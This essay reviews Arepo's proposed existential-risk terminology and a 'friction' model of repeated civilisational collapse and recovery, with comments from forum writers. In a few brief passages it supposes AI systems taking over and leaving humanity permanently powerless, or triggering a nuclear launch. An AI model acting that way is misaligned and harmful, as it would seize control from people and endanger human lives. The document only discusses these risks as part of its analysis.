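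The same commenter noted that contraction is good if average wellbeing is below zero. If ten people each have a wellbeing of −1, halving their number raises the total from −10 to −5. Arepo set this aside as out of scope as well. Such an event would still be a contraction, but it would no longer belong under regress. Michael Dickens later raised a similar worry in response to the 2025 essay, arguing that an interstellar future could be much worse than dying out on Earth if it spread wild animal suffering. Arepo thought this fair, but found it hard to imagine people filling the universe with anything like wild animals, given how much control they would have. Arepo did allow that they might end up with something much worse, such as planetwide factory farms.

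### How large is "noteworthy"?

Arepo criticised the older definitions for not specifying their thresholds, but doesn't say how large a "noteworthy" or "noticeable" change has to be either. The loss from the financial crisis in the earlier example was only 0.2 per cent of the loss from extinction. By Bostrom's figures, that is still 10³¹ expected years of life, ten trillion times as many as the Earth could support in a billion years.

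The vagueness does less harm here than in Ord's definition, where moving the threshold could change people's estimates of the risk. The probability of some longtermist regress this century is close to 1 on almost any reading, so people would learn little from it. They would have to ask how large the regress was likely to be, as Arepo wants them to.

The line between milestone and sub-milestone contractions is more troublesome, because Arepo also calls milestone contractions "milestone catastrophes" and regards them as unambiguously catastrophic. Under Arepo's second requirement, milestones should be relatively discrete, but Arepo admits that some are hard to define. It isn't obvious what counts as an industrial revolution, or whether a good enough system of bunkers could count as a self-sustaining colony.

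We also can't tell how much we have lost from the fact that we have passed a milestone backwards. Suppose that a collapse to preindustrial life lowers our chance of settling the universe from 50 to 45 per cent, because the survivors will probably rebuild. A world government that bans spaceflight, but keeps all existing technology, might lower it from 50 to 5 per cent. Only the collapse would be a milestone catastrophe, although the ban would lower our chance by nine times as much. With the new terms, we no longer have to decide whether either state is "unrecoverable", but someone choosing between the two states still needs the percentages.

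### Whether anyone adopted the terms

Arepo recommended "new, cleaner terms" that encourage probabilistic thinking. This was a reply to Ardenlk, who had objected to using "existential risk" for extinction alone, a change Arepo wasn't proposing. Arepo expected people to keep using "existential risk" because the term is so common in the literature, but perhaps less often, or mainly in less probabilistic discussions such as those about population ethics.

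The existing literature was not entirely consistent. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) reports that the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "existential safety" to mean preserving existence, and that this differs from Bostrom's usage. Redefining "existential risk" again would have made the inconsistency worse, so Arepo's decision to propose new terms seems right, though they will only help if people use them.

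Eleven days before Arepo's first post, forum users discussed a much smaller change in the comments on *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym*. Gordon Worley mentioned a fairly standard argument against separating extinction risk from existential risk, which is that the second already covers the first. Matt Sharp thought acronyms too often make things harder to understand for no good reason. Since even an acronym met objections, Arepo's "preindustrial technological milestone contraction" was unlikely to catch on.

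One reader of the second post said the community should start using Arepo's terms. Another liked "milestone contraction" but found some of the other terms a little nit-picky. There is little sign that other writers adopted the terms. Greaves kept "existential catastrophe" in 2023 and tried to define it better, and *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* still refers to "X-Risks".

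Arepo has mostly dropped the proposed terms as well. In the 2025 essay, which has "existential risk" in its title, Arepo asks how a catastrophe would change the probability of "flourishing", defined as becoming stably interstellar. Arepo says that the 2022 posts were probably too complex and that the essay heavily simplifies them. In a reply to Dickens, Arepo uses "trajectory changes", the older term that "longtermist progress" and "regress" were meant to replace.

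## Whether extinction has stood in for every long-run loss

Longtermists usually say they want to reduce existential risk, but Arepo argues in the 2025 essay that in practice they mostly try to prevent extinction. If so, Bostrom and Ord's broad definitions have had less effect than one might expect, because people count unrecovered collapse as an existential risk but leave it out of their priorities. Arepo then tries to estimate how large the neglected losses would be.

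Besides Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, Arepo quotes an introduction to longtermism by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which says the view mainly "makes it more important to urgently address extinction risks in the present". Charlie Guthmann's impression in *We Should Give Extinction Risk an Acronym* (2022) was that people sometimes say "x-risk" when they mean extinction risk because they want something short. These quotations and impressions don't show how longtermists divided their money or time, but they are consistent with what others remember. Hutchinson recalled in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) that a decade earlier, people who cared about the very distant future had often concentrated on preventing anything that could wipe out humanity.

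In 2022, Arepo blamed maxipok, the rule that people should avoid existential catastrophe, for the focus on extinction. Bostrom had offered it only as a rule of thumb, but Arepo thought longtermists had come to treat it almost as an absolute principle, and knew of no rigorous defence of the change. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the focus on extinction. Permanent collapse is also an existential catastrophe, so someone who followed maxipok too strictly would ignore small setbacks but still care about such a collapse.

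### What Ord's low estimates mean

In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Arepo argues that Ord in particular treats extinction as most of existential risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. His estimates are 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Arepo presumes that Ord doesn't think nuclear and climate catastrophes are that much less likely to happen than the other two, and infers that the estimates differ because AI and pandemics could kill everyone.

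This inference is missing a step, because Ord's figure for nuclear war combines the probability of a war with the probability that the war would destroy humanity's potential. The second probability is small if a war probably wouldn't kill everyone and the survivors would probably rebuild. Someone could think a collapse with no recovery is just as bad as extinction and still estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000.

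Ord's remarks elsewhere support this reading. 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, includes an older one in which Ord says he finds it very hard to see how nuclear war could end civilisation everywhere. He also repeats his argument that survivors would probably rebuild, since civilisation has started several times before. He isn't especially confident, though, and treats failure as a real possibility. Some people see a 99.9 per cent chance of recovery, and others a 90 per cent chance of failure.

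The AI figure doesn't support Arepo's inference much either. The inference holds only if most of that 1 in 10 is extinction, but Ord's definition would also cover an AI takeover that left people alive and permanently powerless. Will MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, thinks that if AI disempowered humanity, the species might still have an 80 per cent or higher chance of continuing past 2100. Ord may disagree, but a person can clearly worry about AI without worrying mainly about extinction.

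A better objection is that Ord counts a nuclear war only if it destroys nearly all of humanity's potential, so his 1 in 1,000 estimate leaves out wars that would make the future somewhat less promising. Suppose such a war had a 5 per cent chance of happening this century and did a tenth as much harm as extinction. The expected loss would equal that from a 1 in 200 chance of extinction, five times the figure in Ord's table. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord wonders whether he might be "analysing it at the wrong level", since smaller collapses are more likely and might do more harm overall, even if recovering from them is easier.

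### What counts as recovery

Estimates of recovery are hard to compare because writers use "recovery" to mean different things. In 2022, Arepo found examples ranging from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds. The section of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on recovery from extreme catastrophes goes only as far as the first industrial revolution. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched civilisational collapse and recovery, seems to switch from current levels of technology in a summary to industry in the details. Ord starts much lower, from life before farming.

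These differences affect the odds. Civilisation arose several times, but there has been only one industrial revolution, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin pointed out to Ord. We can infer little from evidence that survivors would build cities again about whether they would build steam engines, and even less about whether they would build spacecraft.

Rodriguez also examined the narrower question of whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She thought extinction fairly unlikely even if 99.99 per cent of people died, leaving 800,000, partly because scattered groups of survivors wouldn't all die out at once. She set aside the possibility that humanity would survive but stagnate, so her findings give little idea of whether the survivors' descendants would ever reach other stars.

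In the 2025 essay, Arepo defines recovery as regaining technology up to the point where a civilisation could cause its own collapse, and no further. The chance of flourishing after a catastrophe is then the product of two others:

P(flourishing after catastrophe) = P(recovery) × P(flourishing given recovery)

Arepo found a reasonably large literature on the first factor and almost nothing on the second. Arepo guesses that people assume rebuilding is the hard part, and that if humanity has done something once, it can do it again as often as necessary.

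### Units of extinction

Arepo measures a catastrophe by how much it lowers the probability of flourishing, as a share of what extinction would take away:

cost = (P before − P after) ÷ P before

If a catastrophe lowers the chance of flourishing from 50 to 40 per cent, the loss is 0.2 "units of extinction", the ratio of the 10 points lost to the 50 that extinction would remove. Greaves's definition compares much the same ratio with a threshold, whereas Arepo uses the ratio without one.

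Arepo says the loss from a catastrophe can be higher than 1, which isn't possible if the unit is only a ratio of probabilities. When Michael Dickens found the unit hard to understand, Arepo replied that it is the expected future value that would be lost if extinction happened today. By that definition, a catastrophe that changed the expected value of the future from 50 to −50 would be a loss of 2 units.

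### The friction model

To estimate the probabilities, Arepo supposes that a civilisation needs N years to get through its time of perils and has an annual risk r of causing its own collapse. It has to avoid collapse in every one of those years, so its chance of success is

(1 − r)^N

Each collapse then multiplies N by a number called friction, because earlier civilisations have used up the easiest resources and later ones develop more slowly. For the kth civilisation, the chance is

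(1 − r)^(N × friction^(k − 1))

Arepo illustrates this with a civilisation that gets all its food from one very tall apple tree. If friction is 2, the first civilisation picks all the apples in the lowest 100 metres, the second picks up to 300 metres and the third up to 700. Some real resources, such as fossil fuels, are gone once people burn them. Others, such as copper and phosphorus, still exist after use but are spread so thinly that collecting them takes far more effort.

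Arepo admits that the inputs are rough. For r, Arepo uses 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, based on published estimates of nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe, and 1.6 per cent, based mainly on nuclear near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. N is measured in years from 1945. Its lowest value, 120 years, comes from doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony would take, and its highest, 360 years, comes from a poll of five people.

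The highest r is probably too high, since a nuclear war wouldn't necessarily bring down civilisation. The lowest N looks too low, because a Mars colony isn't an interstellar civilisation, and Zach Weinersmith, who researched a book on space settlement, told 80,000 Hours that a colony able to survive the loss of Earth would need around a million people, perhaps many more. He allows that AI could speed things up.

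The most hopeful inputs are an r of 0.1 per cent and an N of 120. Humanity has already survived 80 of the 120 years, so its chance of surviving the other 40 is 0.999^40, or 96 per cent. A second civilisation would have to start from the beginning and, with a friction of 4, would need 480 years, so its chance would be 0.999^480, or 62 per cent. The loss from the collapse would therefore be about 0.36 units of extinction.

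Arepo's comparison stops at the next civilisation, but if that one collapsed too, a third could try, and then a fourth. Arepo doesn't add up these later chances, though the formula allows it. The last column below includes all of them, both after the collapse and in humanity's chances before it, assuming that every collapse leaves survivors who always recover.

| Friction | Next civilisation's chance | Cost, counting only the next civilisation | Cost, counting all later ones |
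|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 84% | 0.12 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With a friction of 16, the later attempts add almost nothing to the chance of success, because the third civilisation would face more than 30,000 years of peril. With a friction of 1.4, however, the third civilisation has a 79 per cent chance of success and the fourth has a 71 per cent chance, and the chance that every attempt fails is less than one in a thousand. The loss from the collapse is then about a two-hundredth of what the simpler comparison implies.

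Arepo is right that with any friction above 1 the odds eventually fall almost to nothing, however many attempts remain, but at a friction of 1.4 this takes about ten collapses. The essay's tables make the fall look quicker by equating the second civilisation at a friction of 4 with the fourth at 1.4, and the second at 16 with the fifth at 1.4. By the formula, the equivalents at 1.4 should be the fifth and ninth civilisations.

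The figure of 0.0006 depends on generous assumptions. If each recovery had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the loss from a collapse at a friction of 1.4 would be about 0.11 units, nearly all of it from the risk of not recovering. Arepo quotes MacAskill as putting the chance below 90 per cent if the easily accessible fossil fuels are gone, so this assumption isn't especially pessimistic. Arepo wanted to draw attention to what happens after recovery, but if friction is low, whether civilisation recovers may matter more. Less optimistic values of r and N also increase the loss. With an r of 0.3 per cent and an N of 155, it is 0.13 units at the same friction, even if every recovery succeeds.

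Part of the loss comes from having to start again, whatever resources remain. If friction were 1, meaning no depletion, the next civilisation would still have to live through all 120 years, and its chance would be 89 per cent. Starting again therefore accounts for 0.08 of the 0.12 units lost in the table, or about two-thirds. Dickens noticed something like this, commenting that the equation seemed to contain an argument about repeated exposure to catastrophe that differed from the one in Arepo's prose. Dickens also thought the apple tree illustrated the difficulty of recovery better than the difficulty of flourishing afterwards, since a civilisation that has rebuilt its ladders can reach the apples again. Arepo agreed that the parable needed fixing.

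The model also keeps r the same for every civilisation. Arepo's more flexible 2023 model, *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, estimated the chances of moving between stages such as preindustrial, industrial and multiplanetary. It treated our own time of perils separately from all later ones, partly because later civilisations would have at least one cataclysm to learn from. Letting r vary could matter a lot, because in the 2025 formula halving r almost exactly cancels a friction of 2. In response to the essay, Guthmann suggested that a society short of non-renewable resources might have to become more sustainable, which would lower its risk of collapse, or that leftover nuclear weapons might raise the risk. Arepo thought it was probably fine to treat the factors as independent as a starting point.

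### Does the conclusion survive the uncertainty?

Arepo concludes that longtermists should try to prevent lesser catastrophes "almost as urgently" as extinction, and arguably more urgently if the lesser catastrophes are more likely. In a comment on 17 November 2025, Dickens objected that this depends on the numbers and doubted that the two were similarly important. Dickens still thought the subject worth exploring, because people tend to neglect whatever they rank second, and asked which assumptions would make other catastrophes a higher priority than AI.

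Arepo replied the next day with a rough calculation that assumes a 1 to 2 per cent annual risk of a non-extinction catastrophe. Over ten to twenty years, that comes to 10 to 33 per cent (Arepo says 20 to 35). If a collapse lowers the chance of flourishing by a tenth, the expected loss is 1 to 3 per cent of the loss from extinction. Among people worried about AI, Arepo considers this threat substantially bigger than the more conservative estimates of AI risk and substantially smaller than the most pessimistic ones.

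But those annual risks are near or above the top of the essay's range. With an r of 0.1 per cent, an N of 120 and a friction of 1.4, the expected loss over twenty years is only about 0.002 units, even ignoring later attempts. Raising r to 1.6 per cent makes it about 0.24, because collapse becomes more likely and the next civilisation becomes much less likely to succeed. These figures differ by a factor of about a hundred with the same friction, which Arepo says is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. Dickens seems right that the model doesn't establish the conclusion, though it shows what someone would need to believe to accept it.

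Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilisations might have things as easy as we did, or easier, because of everything we would leave behind. Arepo thinks this would help, but not for long. Much of the metal might corrode within about 500 years, and if 5 per cent is lost in each round of recycling, about half is gone after thirteen rounds.

Scrap metal corrodes, so its value depends on how soon people could use it. Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours that the population could recover from a 90 per cent loss in about 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, or about 240 years at the slower rate of an agricultural society. In either case, people should find plenty of metal. After a loss of 99.999 per cent, recovery at the slower rate would take about 1,200 years, and most of the metal would have corroded by then. Salvage is a decent reason to expect low friction after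 one moderate collapse, but not after a near-total one or a series of them. Arepo's model can't represent this difference because it assumes the same friction after every collapse.

Arepo also concedes that the essay is irrelevant if artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) will arrive in not much more than a decade, would drive humanity extinct if it went wrong, and would solve all our other problems if it went well. Anyone less sure of these three conditions has more reason to care about other catastrophes. For instance, an AI that shut down communications or triggered a nuclear launch might leave survivors who had to rebuild. In a comment collected in *All of Arepo's Comments + Replies*, Arepo denies that a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI this decade is enough to justify current work on AI, because the case also depends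 on when AI might otherwise arrive and on how likely and damaging other catastrophes are. AI has advanced so quickly since October 2025 that the first condition looks considerably more likely in December 2026. The other two remain doubtful, and MacAskill's comment about human survival directly challenges the second.

### Have longtermists moved on from extinction?

Two Forum discussions complicate the charge, although neither began as a reply to Arepo. In March 2025, seven months before the essay, Tremlett (2025) asked users in *Discussion Thread* whether, on the margin, reducing the chance of "our extinction" was better than increasing the value of futures where we survive. "Our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it wouldn't count as extinction if AI killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy.

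William Kiely thought this completely changed the meaning of the statement, and ignored it when voting. Tremlett considered a compromise that would count AI successors as survivors only if they were morally valuable. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what was valuable might then keep disagreeing about what counted as extinction. Cotton-Barratt saw nearly all work on AI risk as a way to improve futures in which intelligent life from Earth continues, with or without humans.

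Another participant, finm, put the chance of extinction in this wide sense at far below 1 per cent this century, and said that most work on existential risk wasn't squarely aimed at preventing it. Peter Wildeford added that much policy work on global catastrophes covers a wide variety of threats. If they are right, work done under the heading of existential risk may already address many lesser disasters, and Arepo's charge is too sweeping. But it was unclear where the losses that interest Arepo fit in this debate. A collapse doesn't kill everyone, yet on Arepo's account it matters mostly because it makes humanity more likely to die out without ever leaving Earth.

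Some people favoured preventing extinction because extinction lasts, and they doubted that people could predictably improve the distant future in other ways. This reason doesn't depend on any confusion over terms. Hutchinson shares the doubt. In the comments on Hutchinson's post, Arepo replied that the increasing scarcity of resources is also a predictable pattern, and that lesser catastrophes aren't negligible just because nobody can assess their harm precisely. That is a reasonable answer, since scattered copper will mostly stay scattered. But scarcity would affect the distant future only if it stopped later civilisations from ever succeeding, and if friction is low enough, it probably wouldn't.

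In her May 2026 post, Hutchinson tries to explain why longtermists had become less focused on extinction over the previous few years. She suggests that alignment had proved more promising than some people expected, that AI was progressing at a speed that gave a few people time to plan how to control it, and that the US government was in a worse state than many had foreseen. She also suspects that some people were simply following the mood around them. In the comments, MacAskill reported a survey from a February 2026 meeting in which AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first and biological risks fifth, though only sixteen people answered. Tobias Häberli agreed that the focus had recently shifted, but remembered more discussion of positive visions of the future a decade ago than two or three years ago.

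Arepo's description of longtermists therefore fits some years better than others, and by 2026 it was becoming outdated. Hutchinson describes people turning to the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. This isn't quite the change Arepo had asked for, because it is closer to Ord's dystopias than to a civilisation that collapses and has to rebuild with fewer resources.
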